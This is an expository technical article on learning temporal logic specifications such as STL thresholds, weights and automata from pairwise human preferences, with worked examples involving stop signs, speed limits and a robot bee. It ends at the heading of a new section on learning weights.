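# Learning Temporal Logic Specifications from Pairwise Preferences over Trajectories

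## Background on trajectories, temporal logic and human comparisons

Learning temporal logic specifications from pairwise preferences means working out an exact condition on how a robot, vehicle or software agent should behave over time. A person provides the evidence by repeatedly choosing the better of two behaviours, and never writes the condition herself.

A self-driving car could learn how its passenger likes to be driven by showing her pairs of simulated approaches to a stop sign and asking which she prefers. In one approach, the car might brake early and creep up to the line; in the other, it might keep its speed for longer and brake harder. After a few dozen answers, the system should have a fair idea of her preferences. But some pairs may include a rolling stop, in which the car slows down but never fully stops. Karagulle, Aréchiga and colleagues (2023) point out in *A Safe Preference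 Learning Approach for Personalization with Applications to Autonomous Vehicles* that drivers sometimes prefer rolling stops even though they are illegal. A system that only imitated the passenger's choices could learn to run the sign, so it has to learn her preferences among legal approaches while still obeying the rule.

This requires a language that can express the rule and provides a way to rank the behaviours that obey it.

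### Signals and the operators of signal temporal logic

A trajectory is a record of one behaviour over time. The car's trajectory lists its position x(t) and speed v(t) at each time t. A numerical record like this is called a signal. The simplest condition on a signal is a predicate, which is true or false at a single moment. By convention, a predicate has the form f(s(t)) ≥ 0, where s is the signal and f is a function of its current value, so "speed is at most 5" becomes 5 − v(t) ≥ 0.

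Signal temporal logic (STL), which Maler and Ničković (2004) introduced in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, joins predicates with "and", "or" and "not", and adds operators that range over time. Each of these carries an interval [a, b], counted from the present moment t:

- "always[a,b] φ" holds at t if the condition φ holds at every moment from t + a to t + b.
- "eventually[a,b] φ" holds at t if φ holds at one or more of those moments.
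- "φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂" holds at t if φ₂ holds at some moment t′ between t + a and t + b, and φ₁ holds at every moment from t up to t′, leaving out t′ itself.

An operator without an interval covers the whole remaining trajectory, and no window extends past the end of a finite recording. Operators can also be nested. In a later article, Maler and Ničković give the example of a circuit whose signal x must always stay below 6 in absolute value. Whenever a trigger occurs, |x| must also drop below 1 within 600 time units and stay there for at least 300 more. This second requirement is an "always" inside an "eventually" inside another "always".

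Karagulle and colleagues build the stop-sign rule from the same pieces. The car must eventually stop before the sign and stay stopped there, and it must never roll backwards.

### Robustness

Two legal stops both satisfy the rule, so a verdict of true or false cannot rank them. Robustness can. It is a number, written ρ(s, φ, t), that measures how strongly the signal s satisfies or violates the formula φ at time t. The tutorial *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* by Tumova, Verhagen and Vahs (2026) credits the idea to Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*. There are several variants. The usual one starts from the predicates and works outwards:

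- For a predicate f(s(t)) ≥ 0, robustness is simply f(s(t)).
- For "not φ", it is −ρ(s, φ, t).
- For "φ₁ and φ₂", it is the smaller of the two values; for "φ₁ or φ₂", the larger.
- For "always[a,b] φ", it is the minimum of ρ(s, φ, t′) over all t′ in [t + a, t + b]; for "eventually[a,b] φ", the maximum.
- For "φ₁ until[a,b] φ₂", take each t′ in [t + a, t + b] in turn. Find the lowest robustness of φ₁ over the moments from t up to but excluding t′, and compare it with the robustness of φ₂ at t′. Keep the smaller. The answer is the largest of these numbers over all t′. (If t′ = t there are no earlier moments to check, and the empty minimum counts as +∞.)

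A conjunction takes the lowest value among its parts, and an "eventually" takes the highest value its subformula reaches over time. Karagulle and colleagues give a small example with the formula "eventually (−s₁ ≥ 0 and s₂ ≥ 0)" and a signal that has two coordinates and four time steps, s₁ = [1, −1, −2, −2] and s₂ = [1, 1, 1, 2].

| Time | −s₁ | s₂ | smaller of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
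| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

"Eventually" takes the largest entry in the last column, so the robustness is 2. If the formula began with "always" instead, the robustness would be the smallest entry, −1, which comes from time 0.

Robustness is sound, meaning that a signal satisfies the formula if its robustness is positive and violates it if its robustness is negative. This follows from the recursion. "And" and "always" take a minimum, which is positive only if all its entries are. "Or" and "eventually" take a maximum, which is positive as soon as one entry is. "Not" flips both the sign and the truth value. Since the sign is correct for the predicates, it is therefore correct for the whole formula.

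Soundness depends on checking φ₁ over the same range of times in both the truth and robustness definitions of "until", which is easy to get wrong. Karagulle and colleagues and Tumova and colleagues both leave the moment t′ out of that range when they define truth, but include it when they define robustness. If φ₂ holds now and φ₁ does not, "φ₁ until φ₂" is true under the first definition but can have negative robustness under the second. The definitions above avoid this contradiction by using the same range in both.

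*Privacy-Preserving Robust Monitoring of Dense-Time Temporal Logic* (2026) notes that a robustness of 0 does not show whether a formula is true. When x is 0, the predicate x ≥ 0 is true and its negation is false, but both have robustness 0. This causes a problem for conditions such as "the car has stopped". The condition v = 0 is short for "v ≥ 0 and −v ≥ 0", and its robustness is the smaller of v and −v, which is never above zero. Every perfect stop therefore has robustness 0. Karagulle and colleagues avoid this by replacing the speed test with a true-or-false signal whose value is +∞ when the car stands still and −∞ when it moves, so that the other parts of the formula determine its robustness.

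In *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, Fainekos and Pappas treat the size of the robustness value as how much a signal can be disturbed before the formula's truth value changes. In the worked example, any shift of less than 2 in the recorded values leaves the formula true, because at time 3 both coordinates have a margin of 2.

A margin of safety does not fully capture a passenger's preferences. The minimum compares metres with metres per second directly, so changing the units can change which part of a formula counts as the weakest. It also depends only on the critical part at the critical moment, so two rides that feel quite different can have the same robustness. Weighted STL, the variant that Karagulle and colleagues use, puts positive weights on the parts and moments of a formula, which changes the size of the robustness but never its sign.

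### Event sequences and automata

Many tasks concern only what happens and in which order. For these, it is convenient to turn the trajectory into a sequence of events by fixing a list of basic statements ("the robot is in the kitchen", "the robot is within wifi range") and recording which are true. Tumova and colleagues start a new entry each time the set of true statements changes. A robot that leaves its charger and crosses the lab to the kitchen then produces {lab, charger, wifi}, {lab, wifi}, {kitchen, wifi}. The sequence is called a word, and each entry is a letter. They also mention taking readings at fixed intervals, which keeps the durations that the first method discards. "The next step" then means the next tick of the clock instead of the next event.

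Linear temporal logic (LTL) describes words using the operators "next", "always", "eventually" and "until", without time intervals. Its standard semantics assumes infinite words, but recordings are finite. In 2013, De Giacomo and Vardi studied the logic on finite words, under the name LTLf, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. In LTLf, "next φ" is false at the last position for any φ, and "φ₁ until φ₂" requires φ₂ to become true by the end of the word.

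Some formulas lose their usual meaning on finite words. On an infinite word, "always eventually φ" means that φ holds infinitely often, and "eventually always φ" means that φ holds at every position from some point on. On a finite word, both mean only that φ holds at the last position. The first half of the stop-sign rule has this form, so on a finite recording it tests only whether the car is standing still before the sign at the final sample. A recording that continues while the car lawfully drives away would fail this test.

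Every LTLf formula has an equivalent deterministic finite automaton (DFA). A DFA consists of a finite set of states, an alphabet of letters, a starting state, a set of accepting states, and a transition function that maps each state and letter to a single next state. It reads a word letter by letter and accepts if it ends in an accepting state. Zaman and Neary (2026), in *When Automata Meet Streams*, use such automata to keep a robot arm's plans within the rules. One of their rules is that the arm must not move the red block until the white block is in place. The DFA for this rule, written as "(red does not move) until (white is in place)", needs three states.

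| State | white not in place, red still | white not in place, red moves | white in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting (start) | Waiting | Broken | Done |
| Done (accepting) | Done | Done | Done |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

If the arm places the white block and then moves the red one, the automaton goes from Waiting to Done and stays there. If the arm moves the red block first, the automaton enters Broken, a sink state from which it can never reach acceptance. If the arm does nothing, the word ends in Waiting and the automaton rejects it, because "until" requires the white block to be placed. Permitting idleness only requires making Waiting an accepting state as well, but this changes the task, and a learner would need evidence about idle robots to tell the two versions apart.

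The general construction, described in the supplement to *LTLf+ and PPLTL+* (2024), converts the formula to a DFA through two intermediate automata. The first is an alternating automaton. Its states are roughly the parts of the formula that the rest of the word must still satisfy, and it can require several of them to succeed at once. Grouping these states into sets gives a nondeterministic automaton, and grouping that automaton's states into sets gives the DFA. Each grouping can increase the size exponentially, so the worst case is doubly exponential in the length of the formula.

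Every LTLf formula can be translated into a DFA, but not every DFA can be translated into an LTLf formula. De Giacomo and Vardi give properties that a finite automaton can check but no LTLf formula can express, such as a word having even length. A method that searches over DFAs therefore searches a larger space than one that searches over formulas, and it may return a DFA with no equivalent formula.

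### Demonstrations, labels and comparisons

The passenger could instead drive the car herself and let the system learn from the recording. Tumova and colleagues list several methods that learn formulas from such demonstrations. One recording captures many details, but making it requires a person who can perform the task. It also shows how she drives, which may not be how she wants to be driven. Karagulle and colleagues cite a finding by Basu and colleagues (2017) that drivers tend to want an autonomous car to drive differently from the way they drive themselves.

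She could also look at one approach at a time and say whether it is acceptable. Her answer is a membership label, which directly indicates which side of the specification's boundary the approach falls on. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) observe that correct labels are enough when the set of candidate specifications is finite. The learner can repeatedly pick two candidates, find a trajectory that one allows and the other forbids, and ask for its label. They add comparisons because people tend to find labels harder to give accurately.

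Comparisons are relative, so if the passenger prefers approach A to approach B, both may still be acceptable or both unacceptable. Suppose she correctly ranks a hundred approaches from best to worst, with every acceptable approach above every unacceptable one. We still cannot tell from the ranking where the acceptable approaches end. Labeling seven approaches as acceptable or unacceptable would be enough to find that point by binary search, whereas without the ranking she might have to label all hundred. Shah and colleagues make the same point in general terms, which explains why their method uses both comparisons and labels.

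Any method that learns from comparisons also needs some assumption about how answers arise. The most common one is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each trajectory A a score u(A) and sets the probability that the person prefers A to B at

P(A preferred to B) = e^u(A) / (e^u(A) + e^u(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(u(A) − u(B))).

The probability depends only on the difference between the scores. Equal scores give each trajectory a probability of one half, a difference of 1 gives the higher-scoring trajectory about 73%, and a difference of 2 gives it about 88%. Fitting the model means choosing the scores that make the observed answers most probable, usually by assuming that u is a function of the trajectory with adjustable parameters. Since the probability never reaches 0 or 1, a stray or contradictory answer makes the fit a little worse but not impossible.

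The Bradley–Terry model is convenient because it makes the strong assumption that a single number per trajectory captures a person's preferences, so any two trajectories can be ordered by their scores. Rahmani and Fu (2025), in *Automata Learning of Preferences over Temporal Logic Formulas from Pairwise Comparisons*, object to this assumption and also let the person answer that she is indifferent between the two behaviours or cannot compare them. Equal scores can represent indifference, but the Bradley–Terry formula cannot represent incomparability because two numbers are always comparable.

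## Deciding what to learn and what a comparison will be taken to mean

A passenger can prefer one trajectory to another while finding both acceptable or both unacceptable. Any method that learns a formula from her answers therefore has to assume some link between "better" and "satisfies the formula". Researchers use three such assumptions, which lead to different conclusions from the same answer and fail in different situations.

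### Three ways to interpret an answer

Under the robustness assumption, the preferred trajectory is the one with the higher robustness. Karagulle and colleagues rely on this in their stop-sign work, using weighted robustness r. They look for weights that make r(s⁺, φ) > r(s⁻, φ) for every pair in which the passenger prefers s⁺ to s⁻. If no weights achieve that, they try to order as many pairs correctly as possible. *Safe and Optimal Learning from Preferences via Weighted Temporal Logic* (Karagulle, Vasile and Ozay, 2025) applies the same method to rankings by splitting each one into all the pairs it contains, so a ranking of 15 trajectories counts as 105 comparisons.

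The membership assumption asks for less, because it ignores the margin by which a trajectory satisfies the formula. Let φ(x) be 1 if trajectory x satisfies φ and 0 if it does not, and write x ≤ y if the person considers y at least as good as x. Shah and colleagues call her preferences membership-respecting for φ if

x ≤ y implies φ(x) ≤ φ(y).

This fails only if x satisfies the formula, y violates it, and she still considers y at least as good as x. She may rank the trajectories that satisfy the formula however she likes among themselves, and likewise those that violate it. If she answers "equal", both x ≤ y and y ≤ x hold, so φ(x) and φ(y) must be the same. If she answers "cannot compare", neither holds, so the answer rules out no formulas.

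The goal assumption, which Rahmani and Fu use, replaces the single formula with several goals. Each trajectory falls under one goal, and the person's ordering of the goals determines her answers. In their example, a robot bee pollinates a garden of tulips, daisies and orchids. Its supervisor is happiest if it starts with the tulips and then moves on to another kind of flower. She is least happy if it pollinates nothing, or only daisies or only orchids. Pollinating only tulips and pollinating two kinds of flower starting with daisies or orchids both rank between these, but she cannot compare them with each other. A strict preference between two trajectories means one falls under a higher-ranked goal than the other. "Equal" means their goals have the same rank, and "cannot compare" means their goals have no order between them.

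Now suppose the passenger's car follows another car towards the stop sign. In approach A, her car always stays at least 5 m behind the other car and reaches 11 m/s. In approach B, it comes within 3 m of the other car, but its speed never exceeds 9 m/s. She prefers A. The table shows how this one answer affects three candidate formulas.

| Candidate | Robustness of A | Robustness of B | Robustness assumption | Membership assumption | Goal assumption |
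|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gap always at least 2 m | 3 | 1 | keeps it | keeps it | rules it out |
| speed always at most 12 m/s | 1 | 3 | rules it out | keeps it | rules it out |
| speed always at most 10 m/s | −1 | 1 | rules it out | rules it out | keeps it only if "violated" ranks above "satisfied" |

For the last column, each formula defines two goals, "satisfied" and "violated". Both approaches satisfy the first formula, so it puts them under the same goal and wrongly predicts that the passenger is indifferent. The second formula has the same problem. The third separates A from B, but she prefers the one that violates it. Rahmani and Fu's method also learns the order of the goals from her answers, so it could infer that she wants the car to go faster than 10 m/s at some point. If the first formula required a gap of 4 m instead of 2 m, A would satisfy it and B would violate it, and it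 would remain a candidate under all three assumptions.

The robustness assumption rules out every candidate in the table that the membership assumption rules out. The same holds in general if no robustness value is exactly 0. If x satisfies a formula and y violates it, x has the higher robustness, so the robustness assumption also requires the person to prefer x. The membership assumption is therefore easier to believe, but the learner gets less information from each answer.

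Some pairs are still very informative under the membership assumption. Suppose the learner is deciding between "speed always at most 10 m/s" and "gap always at least 4 m". A satisfies only the gap formula and B satisfies only the speed formula, so a strict preference for either trajectory eliminates one of the formulas. Shah and colleagues point out that such a pair exists whenever each candidate formula accepts a trajectory that the other rejects, though the person must be able to compare the two trajectories.

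### Why comparisons cannot show where "acceptable" begins

The formula that every trajectory satisfies and the formula that no trajectory satisfies both agree with every possible set of comparisons under the membership assumption. The constraint φ(x) ≤ φ(y) becomes 1 ≤ 1 for the first and 0 ≤ 0 for the second, so it holds whatever the person answers. A learner that starts with both formulas among its candidates can therefore never narrow them to one by asking only for comparisons.

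Deleting the two trivial formulas does not solve the problem. Suppose the passenger strictly ranks fifteen approaches from 1 (best) to 15 (worst). A formula that accepts number 9 must also accept numbers 1 to 8, because she prefers them. The accepted approaches are therefore always the top k, where k can be anything from 0 to 15. Her comparisons fit all 16 values of k equally well, and excluding the trivial cases, k = 0 and k = 15, still leaves 14.

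Four membership labels are enough to find the right cut point. Suppose she would accept the top five. The learner first asks about number 8, which she rejects, so k is between 0 and 7. It then asks about number 4, which she accepts, leaving 4 to 7. She rejects number 6, leaving 4 and 5, and accepts number 5, so k is 5. Each label halves the number of possible cut points, from 16 to 8, 4, 2 and finally 1. Three labels would not always be enough, because three yes-or-no answers have only eight possible outcomes.

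These labels cover only the fifteen approaches she ranked. If the fifth approach kept a gap of 3.2 m and the sixth a gap of 2.9 m, any minimum gap above 2.9 m and up to 3.2 m would fit her answers. To narrow that range, she would have to label new approaches with gaps between those two values.

Ranking the fifteen approaches can take 41 comparisons or more, because they have about 1.3 trillion possible orders, which is more than 2⁴⁰. The ranking saves the passenger eleven of the fifteen labels, so it is worthwhile only if labels are much harder to give than comparisons.

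Finding all the items whose quality is above a threshold does not require a full ranking. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2019) study this problem in *Thresholding Bandit Problem with Both Duels and Pulls*, using both direct ratings and comparisons. They point out that ordering two nearly identical items is wasteful when both are far above the threshold. Their algorithm alternates between rough ranking and binary search, and stops comparing items once it is clear which side of the threshold they are on. In examples with few items near the threshold, the number of direct ratings it needs grows only with the square of the logarithm of the number of items, whereas without comparisons the number needed grows at least linearly.

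The goal assumption also does not fix the boundary between acceptable and unacceptable goals. The bee's supervisor has ordered her four goals, but she has not said which of them are good enough. If every goal she prefers to an acceptable one must also be acceptable, there are six possibilities. She could accept nothing, only the top goal, the top goal and either one of the middle two, everything except the bottom goal, or everything. Three labels are always enough to identify which possibility holds, if she labels the two middle goals first.

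The robustness assumption has the same limitation if the thresholds have to be learned. Changing "gap always at least 2 m" to "gap always at least 3 m" lowers the robustness of every trajectory by 1. Their order stays the same, so no comparison can distinguish between the two formulas. The same is true of a longer formula with "not" only in front of predicates if every predicate becomes stricter by the same amount, because each minimum and maximum, and therefore the robustness, drops by that amount. Karagulle and colleagues avoid this by fixing the thresholds before learning the weights.

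Bradley–Terry scores have the same freedom, since adding a constant to all of them does not change any preference probability. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) removes this freedom for a reward model by adding an option to reject a response, which sets the zero point.

### When the assumptions fail

Suppose the passenger prefers a rolling stop to a full stop, but the traffic rule requires a full stop. If the formula already contains the rule, then under the robustness assumption no choice of weights can reproduce her preference, because weights never change the sign of the robustness. Karagulle and colleagues' method counts the pair as one it cannot satisfy and chooses weights to fit the others, which is the right behavior when the rule is a legal requirement.

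The membership assumption causes more trouble if the learner has to discover the rule. Her answer eliminates the correct rule, because that rule accepts the full stop and rejects the rolling stop she prefers. A laxer candidate, such as "slow to below 2 m/s before the line", accepts both and survives. If the learner already has correct labels for both approaches, no formula fits both the labels and the comparison, so the conflict is at least detectable. Without those labels, the learner could return the laxer rule with no sign of a problem.

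Under the goal assumption, the learner ranks rolling stops above full stops without contradiction. This ranking describes the passenger's taste accurately, but a car should not act on it.

Part of the problem is the word "acceptable". The passenger may regard rolling stops as acceptable, so her preferences can meet her own standard but not the law's. It is safer to keep the two standards separate. In one experiment, Shah and colleagues give a robot a fixed rule, to avoid lava and reach a recharging tile, and have it learn only an additional rule about drying off between water and recharging. The final specification joins the two rules with "and", so nothing learned from the person can weaken the fixed rule. Karagulle and colleagues show their human participants only approaches that obey the traffic rules.

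The robustness assumption can fail even among legal approaches, because robustness depends only on the worst moment. Take "gap always at least 2 m" over two moments. Ride C has a margin of 1 m at both, ride D has 1 m and then 5 m, and ride E has 5 m and then 1 m. A passenger who dislikes staying close for long would prefer both D and E to C, but no weights give both of them higher robustness than C. If the first moment has the smaller weight, or the weights are equal, C and D both get their robustness from the first moment and tie. If the second moment has the smaller weight, C and E tie.

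Karagulle, Cardona and colleagues (2026) note in *Expressive Power of WSTL Formulas for Learning to Rank* that, until recently, researchers assumed weighted robustness could express the preferences they wanted to learn. The paper gives examples of orders that no weights can produce. It also shows that two formulas satisfied by the same trajectories can allow different orders, so the way an expert writes a formula matters even if its meaning does not change.

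The membership assumption can fail if the person judges acceptability and preference by different standards. A passenger might call a ride acceptable if it gets her to a meeting on time, but choose between rides by how smooth they feel. She may then prefer a smooth late ride to a jerky punctual one. Xu and colleagues use a weaker assumption, which allows an acceptable item to lose to an unacceptable one as long as every acceptable item is more likely than every unacceptable one to beat a randomly chosen opponent.

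The goal assumption does not suit a passenger who always wants a slightly larger gap. Under it, all trajectories with the same goal are equally good, so she would need a new goal for every small difference. The assumption also depends heavily on "equal" answers, because Rahmani and Fu's algorithm puts two trajectories in the same rank only if a chain of such answers connects them. If the questionnaire forces her to choose a winner every time, each trajectory she sees gets its own rank.

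### Choosing what to learn

What to learn depends first on how much of the specification is already known. If an expert can write the complete formula, including its thresholds, the learner only has to find the weights. If the expert knows the structure but not the numbers, the learner has to find the thresholds and time limits. For example, Shah and colleagues imagine a new car learning how long its owner will wait to reach her destination and how close she is comfortable being to other cars. If the structure is unknown too, a learner can search for an automaton, but someone still has to decide which events to record.

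The number of answers a person can give is also a serious constraint. Rahmani and Fu tested their algorithm on simulated answers from the bee garden. It recovered the correct preference automaton in 9 out of 10 trials when given 200 random event sequences, each compared with half of the others. Each trial therefore used at least 10,000 comparisons, although well-chosen questions might reduce the number. Karagulle and colleagues' participants judged fifty different pairs per driving scenario, and the researchers found that even this could be overwhelming.

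| What to learn | What must be known first | Answers needed | Assumption | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds and time limits | The structure of the formula | Comparisons and some membership labels | Membership | Without labels, the boundary stays open |
| Weights | The complete formula, including thresholds | Strict comparisons or rankings of trajectories that satisfy it | Robustness | No weights may reproduce the person's order |
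| One automaton | The events to record and any fixed rules | Membership labels, with comparisons to reduce their number | Membership | Preferring a violation can eliminate the correct automaton |
| Several ranked goals | The events to record | Many comparisons, with "equal" and "cannot compare" allowed | Goal | The ranking does not show which goals are acceptable |

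## Learning thresholds and time limits

An expert may write "the speed is always at most c" without knowing what number c should be. For such cases, *Parametric Identification of Temporal Properties* (Asarin, Donzé and colleagues, 2012) introduced parametric STL, in which letters can replace some of the thresholds or the endpoints of some time intervals in a formula. Replacing every letter with a number gives an ordinary STL formula. For example, setting τ = 10 and c = 5 turns "always[0,τ] speed ≤ c" into "always[0,10] speed ≤ 5".

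### Monotone parameters

Raising c in "always speed ≤ c" can only add to the set of trajectories that satisfy the formula, because a car that never exceeds 5 m/s also never exceeds 6 m/s. Asarin and colleagues say that such a parameter has positive polarity. A parameter has negative polarity if raising it can only remove trajectories from the set. The time limit τ has positive polarity in "eventually[0,τ]", because a longer window adds moments at which the condition could hold, and negative polarity in "always[0,τ]", because it adds moments at which the condition could fail.

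A template is monotone if each of its parameters has a polarity that holds for every trajectory. Vazquez-Chanlatte, Deshmukh and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Clustering and Learning for Time-Series Data*, give the example of a template for overshooting, in which a car strays more than *a* metres from its intended path within τ seconds of changing lanes. The template is positive in τ and negative in *a*.

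Some templates are not monotone. For example, if a signal must stay between p + 1 and p + 3, raising p admits some trajectories and excludes others. Using a separate parameter for each limit makes this template monotone, because lowering the lower limit or raising the upper one can only admit more trajectories.

In a monotone template, a single boundary separates the parameter values for which a given trajectory satisfies the formula from those for which it doesn't. For "always speed ≤ c", the boundary is the trajectory's top speed. For "eventually[0,τ] the car has arrived", it is the arrival time.

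Nested templates can make the boundary much harder to compute. Asarin and colleagues tried a template with three parameters, in which a signal that reaches p must fall below p again within s₂ seconds and then stay there for s₁ seconds. With only 16 samples of a signal, the exact calculation took 84 seconds and described the region with 37,709 inequalities. With 32 samples, it exceeded the ten-minute limit. They then switched to testing individual parameter values. By monotonicity, a trajectory that satisfies the formula at one point also satisfies it at every more lenient point, and a trajectory that violates it at one point also violates it at every stricter point. This multidimensional binary search approximated the boundary for all 1,024 samples.

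### What a comparison says about a speed limit

Asarin and colleagues fit templates to trajectories without comparing them. The following results for comparisons are original calculations from the definitions, not published findings.

The passenger compares two rides with top speeds of 5 and 7 m/s, and the template is "always speed ≤ c". A ride's robustness is the smallest value of c − v(t), which equals c minus its top speed. The difference between the two rides is therefore

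(c − 5) − (c − 7) = 2.

As with the minimum gap earlier, the threshold c cancels out when the two robustness values are compared, so the slower ride has the higher robustness for every c. Under the robustness assumption, a preference for the slower ride is consistent with any value of c, and a preference for the faster ride is consistent with none. Fitting a Bradley–Terry model with robustness as its score does not identify c either.

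Under the membership assumption, a preference for the faster ride rules out limits from 5 up to but not including 7, because they accept the slower ride and reject the faster one. A preference for the slower ride rules out no limits, because any limit that accepts the faster ride also accepts the slower one.

Under the goal assumption, "satisfied" ranks above "violated", so the passenger can strictly prefer the slower ride only if it satisfies the formula and the faster one does not.

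| Answer | Robustness assumption | Membership assumption | Goal assumption, "satisfied" above "violated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slower ride is better | any c | any c | 5 ≤ c < 7 |
| Faster ride is better | no c | c < 5 or c ≥ 7 | no c |
| Equal | no c | c < 5 or c ≥ 7 | c < 5 or c ≥ 7 |

The goal assumption makes comparisons look very informative. After the first answer in the table, the learner could show rides with top speeds of 5 and 6 m/s, and an answer of "equal" would narrow the limit to 6 ≤ c < 7. But if she prefers 5 m/s to 6 m/s and 6 m/s to 7 m/s, no value of c fits both answers.

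The membership assumption allows her to have such tastes, but the learner then gains nothing from the comparisons of a passenger who always prefers the slower ride. It still needs labels to find both an upper and a lower bound on her limit. If she accepts a ride at 5 m/s and rejects one at 9 m/s, then 5 ≤ c < 9. If she also prefers a ride at 8 m/s to one at 6 m/s, both must be on the same side of her limit, so either 5 ≤ c < 6 or 8 ≤ c < 9. A label for a ride at 7 m/s then shows which range is correct. Without the comparison, the same label would have left a range twice as wide.

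The learner still has to choose a number from the final range. If the range is 5 ≤ c < 6, setting c to 5 rules out every speed she might reject, while a value close to 6 avoids restricting the car unnecessarily. Asarin and colleagues describe a similar conflict when fitting templates to observed signals. The tightest formula describes the signals most precisely, but a looser one remains true if the signals change slightly.

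### Adding a second condition

Under the robustness assumption, c matters once the formula contains another condition, as in "the speed is always at most c, and the gap is always at least 2 m". The slower ride's smallest gap is 3 m, so its margin on the gap condition is 1. The faster ride's smallest gap is 6 m, so its margin is 4. The table shows each ride's robustness for several values of c.

| c | Slower ride: min(c − 5, 1) | Faster ride: min(c − 7, 4) | Higher robustness |
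|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1 | −1 | slower |
| 7 | 1 | 0 | slower |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | tie |
| 9 | 1 | 2 | faster |
| 10 | 1 | 3 | faster |

A preference for the faster ride now implies c > 8, and a preference for the slower one implies c < 8. This is because the gap caps the slower ride's robustness at 1, while raising the speed limit continues to increase the faster ride's robustness.

If the minimum gap d is also unknown, the same answer shows only whether c + d is above or below 10. A limit of 9 m/s with a gap of 2 m would give the same answer as a limit of 10 m/s with a gap of 1 m.

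Even the conclusion about c depends on the choice of units. If speed is in km/h and the gap is in metres, the tie moves from 8 m/s to 26.2 km/h, or about 7.3 m/s, so the learner draws a different conclusion from the same rides and the same answer. Under the membership assumption, the choice of units does not matter, because it does not change which rides satisfy the formula. Both rides keep the required gap of 2 m, so the second condition does not distinguish them under that assumption, and the conclusions in the first table still hold.

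### What a comparison says about a time limit

The template "eventually[0,τ] the car is within 10 m of the destination" has an unknown time limit, τ, instead of an unknown threshold. A quick ride first comes within 10 m after 20 seconds and stops 8 m from the destination. A slow ride takes 30 seconds but stops 2 m away.

Under the membership assumption, arrival times play the role that top speeds did before. Preferring the slow ride rules out 20 ≤ τ < 30, and preferring the quick ride rules out nothing. Under the goal assumption, with "satisfied" ranked above "violated", preferring the quick ride implies that 20 ≤ τ < 30.

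The robustness assumption works differently for time limits, because changing a time limit changes which moments count. The next table gives the distances at four recorded times and the robustness with τ set to each.

| Time (s) | Quick ride: distance (m) | Slow ride: distance (m) | Quick ride: robustness | Slow ride: robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | −90 | −90 |
| 10 | 40 | 60 | −30 | −50 |
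| 20 | 8 | 20 | 2 | −10 |
| 30 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Of these four values of τ, only 10 and 20 are consistent with preferring the quick ride, and only 30 is consistent with preferring the slow ride. A comparison can therefore narrow down τ even with this single condition.

It may not reflect the passenger's patience, though. The slow ride scores higher at 30 seconds only because it stops closer to the destination, so a passenger who wants a shorter walk would appear to have a longer time limit. Replacing the distance with a true-or-false signal for "has arrived", like the one for standing still in the stop-sign rule, removes this effect. The two rides then differ in robustness only if 20 ≤ τ < 30, where the quick ride scores higher. A strict preference for the quick ride gives the same range as under the goal assumption, and a strict preference for the slow ride fits no time limit.

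### Learning two parameters with labels and comparisons

Comparisons become more useful under the membership assumption when two parameters have opposing effects. In the new-car example from Shah and colleagues, let τ be the owner's longest acceptable journey and d her smallest comfortable distance to other cars. Raising τ or lowering d can only make more rides acceptable. They call such an ordered set of formulas a monotone predicate family.

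A small calculation shows what each kind of question can achieve. Let τ be 5, 10, 15, 20 or 25 minutes and d be 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5 m, which gives 25 candidates. One ride takes 10 minutes and comes within 2 m of another car, while the other takes 15 minutes but stays at least 4 m away.

| Question | Answer | Candidates left |
|---|---|---|
| Is the 15-minute ride acceptable? | yes | 12 |
| | no | 13 |
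| Which ride is better? | the 10-minute ride | 19 |
| | the 15-minute ride | 23 |
| | equal | 17 |
| | cannot compare | 25 |

Each strict preference eliminates some candidates, which could not happen with the speed limit alone. The label still eliminates far more.

The appendix to Shah and colleagues' paper describes this geometrically. When both parameters are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, each ride divides the square of possible values into an accepting region and a rejecting region, and a label shows which region contains the owner's values. The appendix does not give a full procedure for finding values that fit all the answers, but on a finite grid a learner can check each point against every answer.

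Their experiment used square grids with the same number of points on each axis, and they averaged the results over 100 randomly generated target formulas. A program answered in place of a person, using a random preference order that respected membership. The program answered "cannot compare" for about a tenth of the comparisons. Where membership did not force a preference, it strictly ordered about a third of the pairs. The learner chose its questions by weighing their cost against the number of candidates they were likely to eliminate. It could also propose a complete formula, which the program would either confirm or reject with a labeled counterexample.

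Shah and colleagues fixed the cost of a comparison at 1 and set the cost of a label to 1, 2, 4 or 8. The learner asked for fewer labels as their cost rose. Each time the cost doubled, avoiding one label required an average of 2.4 more comparisons. The learner proposed the same number of formulas as one that used no comparisons. The paper's text calls the additional comparisons "membership queries", but the context makes the intended meaning clear. The paper gives the average numbers of labels and comparisons only in a bar chart, whose axis runs up to 14 queries.

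At that rate, comparisons are worthwhile only if a label takes more than 2.4 times as much effort as a comparison. When labels took little effort, adding comparisons occasionally increased the number of labels. Shah and colleagues attribute this partly to the learner's rule of picking the best immediate question, and partly to settings they had tuned for labels that take a lot of effort.

The exchange rate could be worse with real passengers. The simulated preferences must have included many ties, and in the grid above "equal" eliminates more candidates than either strict preference. Someone who nearly always has a favorite would give the learner less information. The program also followed the membership assumption by design, so the experiment cannot show whether people follow it.

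### Other ways of fitting thresholds

Very little published work fits STL thresholds or time limits to comparisons. The closest example is a 2025 conference paper by Shah and colleagues, which relies on labels as well as comparisons. Karagulle and colleagues use comparisons only to learn weights.

Most recent methods learn from evidence other than pairwise preferences. *ILCL* (2025) learns the thresholds in a related temporal logic from demonstrations, and *Video2STL* (2026) describes finding parameter ranges from experts' recordings of locomotion. *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (2026) fits formulas to labeled trajectories, so that robustness is positive for one class and negative for the other. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a teacher labels event sequences and answers questions in ordinary language,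 but the method produces an LTLf formula, which has no numerical time limits.

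## Learning weights among the parts of a given formula

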